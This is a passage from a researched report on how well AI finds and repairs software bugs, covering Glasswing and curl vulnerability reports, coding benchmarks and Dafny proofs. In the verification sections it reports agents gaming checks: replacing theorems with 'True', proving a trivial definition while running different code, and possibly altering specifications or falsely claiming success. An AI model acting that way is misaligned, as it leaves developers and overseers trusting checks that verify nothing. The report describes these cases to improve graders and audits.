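- They confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

The model therefore reported a flaw that wasn't real in 165 cases and overrated a real flaw in 493. Anthropic projects from these rates that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious, which assumes that the unassessed reports resemble the assessed ones. The rates don't apply to the other 16,817 suspected flaws, which the model had rated less serious.

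All of these percentages measure precision. Mozilla's two Firefox scans provide a rare clue about recall. The scan with Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, and the scan with Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. If both models had searched the same code and all the flaws were already there, Opus 4.6 would have found at most 22 of 293, or about 8%. The same model found 47.7% of the known bugs in the changes that Yang and colleagues collected. The earlier Firefox scan may have covered less code, so 8% could be too low. Still, a model probably misses a far larger share of flaws when it searches a whole browser than when it reviews one change.

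### Repairs lag behind reports

Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by 22 May. The number is low partly because many reports were recent and developers usually have 90 days before details become public. Anthropic may also have missed some patches that projects released without an announcement. But several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

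Companies that repair their own code were much quicker. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Mozilla included its 271 fixes in a single release. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who must first check whether a stranger's report is correct.

Later totals show how the backlog developed. A message in the mailing-list archive of Openwall (2026), a security project, gives the May figures for flaws of every severity. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives the November figures.

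| Count, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. In a little over five months, maintainers received about 3,500 more reports and released about 530 more patches. The growth in reports may be slightly larger than the table shows, because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the reported total before the November update.

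Checking is a bottleneck too. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%), but had sent only 1,862 reports to maintainers. Some of the other confirmed flaws duplicated known ones, but Anthropic says that many were waiting because nobody had time to report them. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's June announcement that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations, had already named verification, disclosure and patching as the bottleneck.

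VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and its researcher Patrick Garrity keeps his own list of those Anthropic has found. He counted 442 of them in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities. That is about 0.5% of the entries published in 2026, and attackers are known to have used only two of the 442.

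Garrity also found just 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding the company has reported or plans to report. The dashboard's figure is 629, and neither organisation explains the difference. Garrity compares the 217 with all 37,966 suspected flaws, which makes the repair rate look worse than it is, because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. Only 4% of the 5,087 reported flaws have been fixed by his count, and only 12% by Anthropic's.

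Garrity's reading of the duplicates is less convincing. About 1,650 of the ledger's 7,349 entries are marked "duplicate", which Anthropic's glossary defines as the same bug as another of the company's own findings. Garrity instead takes them as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while the reports sat in a queue. The duplicates mean that the headline count overstates the number of separate flaws, perhaps by a fifth or more if the rest of the candidates are similar, but they don't show that the reports were false.

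The low number of attacks could mean that most of the flaws matter little, or that developers fixed the dangerous ones before attackers learned of them.

### How reports to curl changed

The curl project used to pay people who reported vulnerabilities, but junk submissions became so frequent that it ended the payments on 1 February 2026. In March it began to take reports through the platform HackerOne again, and *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an immediate rise in their number and quality. By May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *26th May 2026*.

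By October, made-up reports had been "practically gone" since the spring, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026). Every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months still showed signs of AI use. The end of the payments may have driven away some people who were sending junk for money. But OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, saw a similar change. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling" and those from Anthropic at least as good as people's (Help Net Security, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026). Better models therefore probably explain most of the improvement.

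Reports now often come with a reproducer, a small program or input that triggers the problem. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a flaw. A reproducer lets a maintainer confirm the behaviour quickly, but it doesn't show whether the behaviour matters for security. Stenberg estimates that each report still takes hours or days to assess, and that good reports take longer than bad ones. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the repair is usually quick.

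The workload became so heavy that curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg writes on his blog (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, 2026) that the maintainers used the month to rest and catch up on other work. He knew of no serious incident as a result, but said it was too early to be sure.

Searches of curl's code were also finding more flaws than ever. The release of 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one that the project rated high severity, a level it had used only twice since 2021. By mid-November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year. In early September, the project's all-time total was 215 security fixes. Few programs have had as much scrutiny as curl, so these findings suggest that other old programs also contain many undiscovered flaws.

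### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the results to their maintainers without human review. By then, the company had found about 29,000 possible flaws and checked only about 6,000. The service avoids this backlog by leaving the checking to maintainers. Anthropic intends it for teams that can already keep up with serious reports.

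On 5 November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdict:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong, and its proposed repair would have introduced the very flaw it described.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Among other reports that year, about 43% were ordinary bugs. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but that bugs were labeled as vulnerabilities much too readily. The project had also recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the 11% figure somewhat.

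Other projects and testers found a similar pattern. Of 74 reports about the encryption library wolfSSL, two were false and five became CVE entries, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). Help Net Security describes a check of 97 findings that an early version of Anthropic's scanner had rated high or critical. Professional testers found that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid.

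| Source of the reports | Number assessed | Real problem of some kind | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, rated high or critical | 1,752 | 91% | 62% confirmed as high or critical |
| Early OSS Scanner, rated high or critical | 97 | 99% | 88% met the criteria for disclosure |
| Reports to wolfSSL | 74 | 97% | 7% became CVE entries |
| OSS Scanner's reports to curl | 45 | 91% | 11% confirmed as vulnerabilities |

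The precision of an AI search can thus be above 90% or near 10%, depending on what counts as a hit. The first two rows cover only the reports the model rated most serious, while it rated 44 of curl's 45 as low. A team with little time could therefore read only the highly rated reports and miss few important flaws if the model seldom underrates dangerous ones, but none of these checks tested whether it does.

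The 36 ordinary bugs count as successes for AI code checking in general, because someone had to repair them. Stenberg points out that they were mostly theoretical, since no user had run into them. Eleven of the reported bugs were still open two weeks later.

### When a search comes back empty

The curl project provided unusually direct evidence that a failed search proves little. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reported that the first scan with Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, found one vulnerability. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more and that OpenAI's Codex Security also listed none. At that time, three vulnerabilities were awaiting the next release.

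The security company AISLE ran its own AI system on curl within a day and sent 29 reports. Six became CVE entries, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). AISLE has an obvious interest in the comparison, but curl's own records support the count. The early September release fixed nine curl vulnerabilities, the three already waiting plus six more. The 22 fixes in October and five in November came later.

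Two leading systems had therefore reported nothing while at least six vulnerabilities remained. Some of the later finds may have been in new code, since curl's developers merge about ten commits a day, but the first six were found too soon for that to be likely. The case is weak evidence of which company has the better system, because the result also depends on the instructions, the computing budget and the software around the model. It does suggest running a different search before trusting an empty result.

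It also doesn't settle the old dispute over whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If curl's vulnerabilities were nearly exhausted, successive searches should have found fewer and fewer. Searches found more in October than in September, although tools, effort and reporting rules all changed in between. The number of fixes therefore depends at least as much on how hard people look as on how many flaws remain.

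Anthropic has argued that searching for vulnerabilities one by one scales poorly and never guarantees security, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. In October 2026 the company had Claude search 25 large projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed to outsiders. Claude found almost 500 problems, one of them 21 years old. After one such report, the developers of OpenSSH, a tool for secure remote access, released a version in which people who haven't logged in can no longer reach about 20% of the code. Any flaws in that code, known or not, are now harder to exploit, so this approach makes a program safer without AI having to find a larger share of its flaws.

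### How fast the searchers are improving

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the cyber tasks that models can complete. In late 2025 it reported that this time was doubling about every eight months, and models released in 2026 have exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the Institute's cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks.

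A doubling every eight months is a 2.8-fold increase in a year, which is close to the growth in code at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the volume of changes rose 3.1-fold in a little over a year. The similarity means little because the two figures measure different things. The Institute's tasks cover many skills besides finding flaws, including some that only an attacker needs, and a model that can work on a task for twice as long doesn't necessarily find twice as many bugs.

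Recall can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep doubling. In CRBugBench, the best Anthropic model's recall rose 1.5-fold in five months, from about one half. The twelvefold rise in Firefox fixes was possible only because the earlier search had found a small share of the existing flaws. Gains that large should become rarer as searches improve, while the volume of code has no such limit.

### Old code, human authors and ordinary bugs

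As in CRBugBench, people wrote most of the code that these searches examined, so the results may not carry over to AI-written code. OpenAI's reviewer, for example, did worse on Codex's code than on human code. But decades of review have removed the easy mistakes from curl and OpenBSD. New, unreviewed code should contain more of those mistakes, so a search might find a larger share of its flaws.

OSS Scanner could help settle whether AI's ability to check code keeps pace with the code AI writes, because it rescans each project for newly introduced vulnerabilities. If maintainers also recorded which commits AI had written, researchers could compare how soon the scanner found flaws in AI-written and human-written code.

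The searches cover more than simple memory errors, which languages such as C allow and memory-safe languages prevent. Stenberg attributes 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. The other 67 depended on what the code was meant to do, which is harder to check mechanically.

Vulnerabilities are still a small minority of defects. The curl release of early September contained 302 bug fixes and nine security fixes, about one in 34. Over the project's history the share is even smaller, at 215 of 14,489. A program that found every vulnerability in a code base could miss nearly all of its bugs.

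When searching for security flaws, a model can also often recognise a problem without knowing much about the customer, because a crash, or a stranger reading someone else's data, is wrong in almost any program. Ordinary review lacks this advantage when the fault is like the one in the shop's order page, which doesn't crash or expose anyone's data.

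## Whether AI can repair the bugs it finds

Finding a bug protects users only if someone then repairs it correctly. In the formula for escaped defects, f is the share of found defects that are repaired correctly. Most evidence on how far AI could raise f comes from benchmarks in which models repair old bugs, and scores on the best-known benchmarks have risen very quickly.

### How the benchmarks judge a repair

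*SWE-bench* (2023) set the pattern that most later benchmarks follow. It contains 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects on GitHub, all of which the projects' developers had already resolved. The model receives the text of an issue and the code as it was before the developers resolved it. The median issue has 140 words, and the code base has almost 1,900 files and 400,000 lines.

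The model then writes a patch, a set of edits meant to fix the problem, and two groups of hidden tests check it. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass if the patch works. Tests in the second group pass on the old code and should still pass if the patch has broken nothing. If the shop's empty order page were one of the issues, the first group might request page 1 for a customer with seven orders, and the second might check that customers can still log in. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

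The best model in the original paper resolved 1.96% of the issues. SWE-agent, a 2024 system that gave a model tools for searching and editing code, resolved 12.5%. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems left after engineers removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. By February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. The rise from 1.96% to 80.9% overstates progress somewhat, because the later set left out many problems on which even a good repair could fail the tests.

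### Tests that reject correct repairs

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82.

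- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description left out. One problem comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests look for a function called `get_annotation`. A model that solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra work. A change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

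The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones that a strong model often failed. If all the other problems were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a lower estimate of 5% to 10%, partly because maintainers had merged the original repair for every issue. But this does not show that the tests would accept a different correct repair.

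If no model could solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Some models passed flawed problems anyway, apparently because they remembered the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from a later version of Django. Every leading model that OpenAI tested for this could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. Models would lack this advantage on new bugs in a company's private code.

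OpenAI recommended that developers switch to *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder benchmark from Scale AI (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,865 problems from 41 projects, with 276 of them from private company code, and leaves out trivial repairs. Deng and colleagues also added written requirements and the names of any new functions, so that correct repairs would fit the tests. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop mainly to the tests, which accept only a narrow set of solutions, though vaguer instructions would also make the task harder.

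In July 2026, SWE-Bench Pro failed a similar audit. The best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), and a group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

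If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that solved every sound problem and nothing else would score 70%, so a score of 80.3% must include at least ten points from broken problems. Some of those passes may be deserved, because a model can correctly guess what an unclear description left out.

The starting score is also doubtful. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 23.3% at medium reasoning effort with a spending limit of $2 per problem. At high effort, it scored 25.9% with the limit and 41.8% without it. If OpenAI measured the 57-point rise from the 23.3% run, more than a quarter of it could have come from larger budgets instead of better models.

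### Tests that accept wrong repairs

A test that rejects a correct repair makes AI look worse than it is, but a test that accepts an incorrect repair matters more to users, because developers may then release a bug they believe they have fixed. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers identified tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair in 9.4% of the public problems, while AI agents identified them in 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the agents overlooked more than half of the weak tests. That is a reason to be cautious about letting agents decide whether a project's tests are good enough.

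METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers to judge the patches instead. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 of the original human patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore scores AI patches relative to that 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. By this measure, the maintainers would have merged about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

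Some of the rejected patches solved the problem but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or left the original bug in place. The models had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human author would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. But the functional failures fit what Chong and colleagues found in C projects, where GPT-4o's patches passed the tests far more often than they were correct.

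METR's maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues involved, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. The two results may still be compatible, because a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong. The sample is also small, so the true share of such issues could be as high as about 19%.

### Repairs that span many lines and files

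Many benchmark repairs are tiny. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines. *SWE-Journey* (2026), a benchmark in which the requests become harder over several rounds, reports that the original repairs changed an average of 14 lines in SWE-bench Verified, 170 in SWE-Bench Pro and 768 in its own tasks.

Models do worse on larger repairs. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) shows this for a newer collection of GitHub issues, and *MobileDev-Bench* (2026) shows it for mobile apps. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports results on SWE-bench Verified for an agent built on openly available models. The table allows comparison of small and large repairs within a row, but not between rows, because the models and projects differ.

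| Source | Success on small repairs | Success on large repairs |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-bench Goes Live!* | 48% (one file, under 5 lines) | under 10% (over 100 lines, or at least three files) |
| *MobileDev-Bench* | 14% to 16% (up to 10 lines) | 0% (over 500 lines) |
| *Kozuchi Agent* | 82% (1 to 4 lines) | 42% (over 100 lines) |

On SWE-Bench Pro, models' success rates fell sharply as repairs touched more files. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still solved more than 10% of the problems that involved ten or more files, while open models solved almost none.

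Patch size may not cause the failures. The association in *Kozuchi Agent* was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for how often other models solved each problem. A long patch can also mean that the agent was struggling. In *TensorBench* (2026), failed patches were longer than successful ones for every agent but one. Codex 5.3 typically made 13 edits when it failed and five when it succeeded, so some of the extra length probably came from repeated attempts.

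*SWE Atlas* (2026) suggests that the connections between edits affect a model's success more than the number of edits does. Its refactoring tasks require changes of 35 to 2,073 lines. Models did worse as the tasks grew, but their results improved slightly on tasks of more than 571 lines, many of which consisted of renaming the same thing throughout a project. On the other tasks, even the best model sometimes changed a piece of code without updating the code in other files that used it.

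The prospects for AI repair are fairly good when a reviewer finds the bug in a new change. Bug fixes are often small, with a median of four lines in the C projects that Chong and colleagues studied. A review comment usually points to the faulty code, whereas an issue often describes only the symptom. A model can fix a bug more easily when told "page 1 should start at item 0" than when told "my order page is empty". Bugs that arise between components are harder to repair because a correct fix may require matching edits in several files.

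Models are still far from solving the harder benchmarks. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) tested agents on repairs across whole code bases. The agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average. The best combination, the model Kimi K3 in the coding tool OpenCode, resolved 49.7%.

### When a model gets its own error back

A coding agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examined how well this works with 86,726 programs that had failed to compile or had crashed. Seven models had written the programs in C, C++, Java and Rust to solve programming-contest problems. Four were small open models (DeepSeek-Coder-v2 and three versions of Qwen2.5), and the others were GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the larger open model gpt-oss:120b. In part of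 the experiment, a model whose program failed received test feedback and could try up to twice more.

The table shows what happened to four types of error. A "fixed" program passed all the tests. A "partly fixed" program no longer had the compilation error or no longer crashed, but still failed the tests.

| Error | Not fixed | Partly fixed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing import (the program never loads a library it uses) | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
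| A variable the program never defined | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
| Incompatible types, such as text where a number belongs | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Out-of-bounds access, such as asking for the eighth item in a list of seven | 67.5% | 28.1% | 4.5% |

Models got rid of the out-of-bounds crash in about a third of cases, but most of those programs still gave wrong answers. The 4.5% is much lower because it counts only programs that are entirely correct, and a program that crashes may also use the wrong method. For f, however, a partial repair can be worse than none, because users notice a crash but may not notice that a program returns the wrong number.

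These success rates probably understate what current agents can do, since they can inspect a running program and use far more capable models. Even among the seven models tested, error counts differed widely. In C++, Qwen2.5 14B made 2,486 compilation errors and gpt-oss:120b made 102. The researchers also used short contest problems, so the results don't reflect how hard it is to find a fault in a large code base.

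The differences between programming languages are more likely to last. When a calculation produces a number too large to store, Rust stops the program during testing, while C, C++ and Java usually continue with a wrong value. Such overflows made up 44% of the crashes in Rust and less than 6% in each of the other languages. The models probably made similar mistakes in all four languages, but many of them caused no crash in the other three, so an agent that repairs only the errors it is shown would leave them in place.

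### AI agents in published security fixes

Benchmarks cannot measure how often developers use AI for real repairs. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of AI agents in the commits cited in GitHub's security advisories, which are public notices about vulnerabilities. They covered all 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026.

Segal and colleagues found such traces for 469 advisories. In 448 cases, a commit directly credited an AI tool, most often Claude. In the other 21, the commit only added instructions or settings for an agent. They checked the matches by hand and discarded 29 because the "Devin" credited was a person, not Cognition's agent.

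Advisories with traces of AI rose from 1.0% of the total in 2025 to 4.1% in 2026, and their monthly share ranged from 6.4% to 9.9% from July to September. The real share is probably higher, because some advisories cite no commit and merging can remove the credit to AI. Developers also use AI on serious flaws. About 53% of these advisories had high or critical severity, compared with 50% of others from the same months.

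None of this shows that the repairs were correct. A credit line does not show how much of the code AI wrote, and the cited commit may contain a test or a release instead of the repair. The study is therefore evidence that developers use AI for security repairs, but it does not give a value for f.

After a bug is repaired, GitHub's review can delay the advisory about it. GitHub had published 10,492 reviewed advisories in 2026 by the date of the search, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. For advisories that projects first published on GitHub, the median wait for review rose from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 days in September. Advisories with traces of AI went through the same queue and were reviewed no faster. GitHub sends automatic warnings to projects that use the affected software only after this review, so a fix can be public for weeks before the warnings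 go out.

### Why better patches may not be enough

The studies above measure parts of f, but none follows a large set of found defects all the way to a correct release. It helps to split f in two:

**f = share of found defects that get a correct patch × share of those patches that developers release**

Patch rates differed widely between the two largest security efforts. Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found. By November 2026, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported through Project Glasswing. In the contest, no maintainer had to confirm the flaw, decide whether the patch suited the project or publish a new version.

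Suppose AI writes a correct patch for 80% of the defects that reviewers find, but developers have time to check and release only half of those patches. Then f is 0.4. In the earlier example, 157 defects escaped when volume doubled, recall rose from 0.50 to 0.75, and f was 0.9. With f at 0.4, 292 would escape, more than the 238 that escaped when volume doubled and recall stayed at 0.50. A team that spends its whole budget on finding bugs could therefore end up with more escaped defects than one that finds fewer and repairs them properly.

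Repeated attempts can raise the share of defects that a model repairs correctly. If its first patch is correct for half of the defects and its second for half of the rest, three quarters end up with a correct patch. But someone has to recognise which first attempts failed. METR's results suggest that existing tests often miss these failures, and the review models that Zheng and colleagues tested sometimes accepted a partial repair as complete. Small repairs with a test that reproduces the bug are the best candidates for automation. For other repairs, a person who knows the project still has to check that the patch solves the reported problem without causing another.

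## Machine-checked proofs of AI-written code

Many wrong repairs pass tests, but a machine-checked proof covers every input the specification allows, so a team no longer has to guess how many violations of that specification its reviewers missed. Models can now write such proofs. If they could write them as quickly as they write code, checking could in theory keep up with any volume of code, provided the specifications are correct.

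### A short function and its proof

Suppose the online shop wants to show customers the amount of their largest order. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, an agent could write this function, where `a` is the list of amounts in cents and `|a|` is its length:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
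{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which the input must meet. Here the customer must have at least one order. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which the result must meet. Here no amount in the list can be larger than the result, `m`. The two `invariant` lines are loop invariants, facts that must be true before and after every pass through the loop. Under the longer one, `m` must be at least as large as every amount the loop has examined so far.

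Dafny checks the function without running it. It turns the code into logical claims called proof obligations and gives them to a solver, the kind of program that Blain and Noiseux used to find flaws. Each invariant must be true when the loop starts, and each pass must keep it true. When the loop ends, the invariants must imply the postcondition. If the solver shows that no values can break any of these claims, the function meets its specification for a list with any number of orders.

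| Change to the function | Dafny's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the precondition | rejects | an empty list has no first amount to read |
| Stop the loop one order early | rejects | the last order could be the largest |
| Delete the longer invariant | rejects, though the code still works | nothing links the loop to the postcondition |
| Start with `m := a[0] + 1` | accepts, though the code is wrong | the result is still at least as large as every order |

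A test would miss the early stop unless the largest order happened to come last, whereas Dafny always rejects it. Rejecting working code is an annoyance that no tool can avoid entirely, because Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker. The last row is the dangerous one, because the specification did not require the result to be one of the amounts in the list. A customer with orders of 30 and 20 cents would see a largest order of 31. Adding the postcondition `m in a`, with a matching invariant, would make Dafny reject the faulty version.

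### Why a wrong proof is safer than a wrong specification

A model that writes a bad proof wastes time, but it can't make a sound checker accept a faulty program, so people don't need to read the proof. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. The system has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code. The proof checker Rocq can check all of it, though it is too long for any reviewer to read.

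This safety depends on closing some loopholes. Proof languages usually let programmers assume a fact without proving it, which is useful in unfinished work but could let an agent skip a proof. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) warns that an agent may also change the specification or wrongly claim that a program has passed. A simple program can catch many of these cases by comparing the specification before and after the agent's work and rejecting unproved assumptions.

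A subtler trick is to prove one definition of a function correct and run another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026), a benchmark of verified software, describes an agent that had to write a shortest-path function. The agent defined the function as whatever output satisfied the specification, which made the proof trivial, and then attached an ordinary algorithm for the computer to run. That algorithm agreed with the reference version on 20,440 generated graphs, but the proof didn't cover it. The benchmark's grader now forbids this construction.

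It is much harder to catch a wrong specification mechanically, because the checker has nothing to compare it with. The sources describe several ways for one to go wrong:

- **It leaves something out.** Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, wrote specifications for 1,006 programming-contest problems and tried to break them with deliberately wrong outputs. They found 60 incomplete postconditions among the roughly 850 they could test this way. One problem asked for the first and last positions of a number in a list, or -1 if it was absent, and its postcondition accepted the answer -9 and -8.
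- **It becomes empty.** Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, had agents translate CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, from Rocq to another proof checker, Lean. An audit found that the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with the word "True", which is trivial to prove. The project had still built without errors.
- **It copies the code.** *DafnyBench* (2024), a set of verified programs, shows two examples from an earlier benchmark in which the specification closely repeats the implementation. A proof then confirms whatever the code does, bugs included.

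Researchers can test a specification before anyone writes code for it. Feng, Kafle and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, did this with randomly generated examples and found defects in the reference specifications of existing benchmarks. Like other testing, this may miss a defect if the examples don't include a case that reveals it.

### Models now write proofs much better

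DafnyBench removed the hints, such as loop invariants, from 782 verified programs and asked models to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept each program. In the original study, the best model succeeded on about 68%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that a later run with the same prompts reached about 89% for the best single model and 96% for all models combined.

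*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) raised the result for one system to 92.7%, or 725 of the 782 programs. The system gives a model Dafny's error messages and lets it try again, up to 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68.5% in a single attempt, so the feedback added about 24 points. The paper claims a lead of 6.5 points over the best earlier result, but its lead over the 89% result is less than four. The original programs were also public on GitHub, so models may have seen some of the missing hints in training.

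DafnyBench supplies the code and the specification, and the model only has to fill in the proof. Two other benchmarks test whether a model can write the code, the specification and the proof. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has 189 tasks in Lean, and VeriContest has 1,006 problems in Rust. The table shows how well the best model did on each benchmark with one attempt.

| Skill | VERINA, 2025 (OpenAI o3) | VeriContest, 2026 (GPT-5.5) |
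|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 72.6% | 97.5% |
| Writing the specification | 52.3% | 57.2% |
| Writing the proof | 4.9% | 13.8% |
| All three on the same problem | not compared here | 6.8% |

The columns cover different tasks, so they don't measure a year of progress. They do show that writing code is far easier for models than proving it correct. But a single attempt without tools understates what models can do. On 200 of the VeriContest problems, GPT-5.5 wrote accepted proofs for 14.5% after one round of error messages and 48.5% after ten.

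Agents with full access to a proof checker do even better. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three such agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short functions in Lean. The best agent completed 59 of the tasks from description to proof, compared with one in the original study. The rest failed largely because the benchmark's own reference specifications were arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 tasks, a finding that its creators accepted.

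The agents succeeded on up to 96.2% of tasks with sound specifications. That figure relies partly on the agents' own judgment of whether the specifications they wrote were valid, although the researchers inspected the strongest agent's work. So proof is no longer the main obstacle for the best agents on short functions. Half of CLEVER's specifications were questionable, even though people had checked them before publication.

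### Specifications for real bug reports

Most requests for changes to real software lack the clear descriptions that come with short exercises. For *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write formal specifications for the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agents could see the developers' fix for each issue, and the specifications went through a series of automatic checks for errors. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same issues with different kinds of help.

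| What the agent had | Issues on which the repair passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Only the issue and the code | 85.0% |
| A tool for proofs, with the agent writing its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The names of the functions to change | about 88% |
| A correct specification | about 95% |

The agent did no better when it wrote its own specification and proved its code against it. AI auditors accepted only 56% of the specifications the model wrote on its own. The most common fault, in 42.5% of them, was covering only part of what the issue required. For example, an agent might prove that the shop's page function is correct but never specify the web page that calls it with the wrong number.

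The correct specification added about ten points, but a developer would rarely have one like it, since the people who wrote it had already seen the answer. The proofs also cover only a translation of the changed code, with assumptions about the rest of the project, and not the Python program itself.

The study adds to the evidence that tests miss wrong repairs. An auditor searched for inputs on which the agent's patch and the developers' repair behaved differently, and found some for nearly a third of the patches that had passed every test. For 58.2% of all issues, the agent's patch passed every test and the auditor found no such input. Some of the differences may be harmless, because an issue can allow more than one behaviour.

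The length of specifications is another problem. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports 117 lines of specification for SWE-Proof tasks and 16 for DafnyBench tasks. A person who had to check 117 lines of logic instead of a typical 14-line repair would have more work and need rarer skills.

### From single functions to whole repositories

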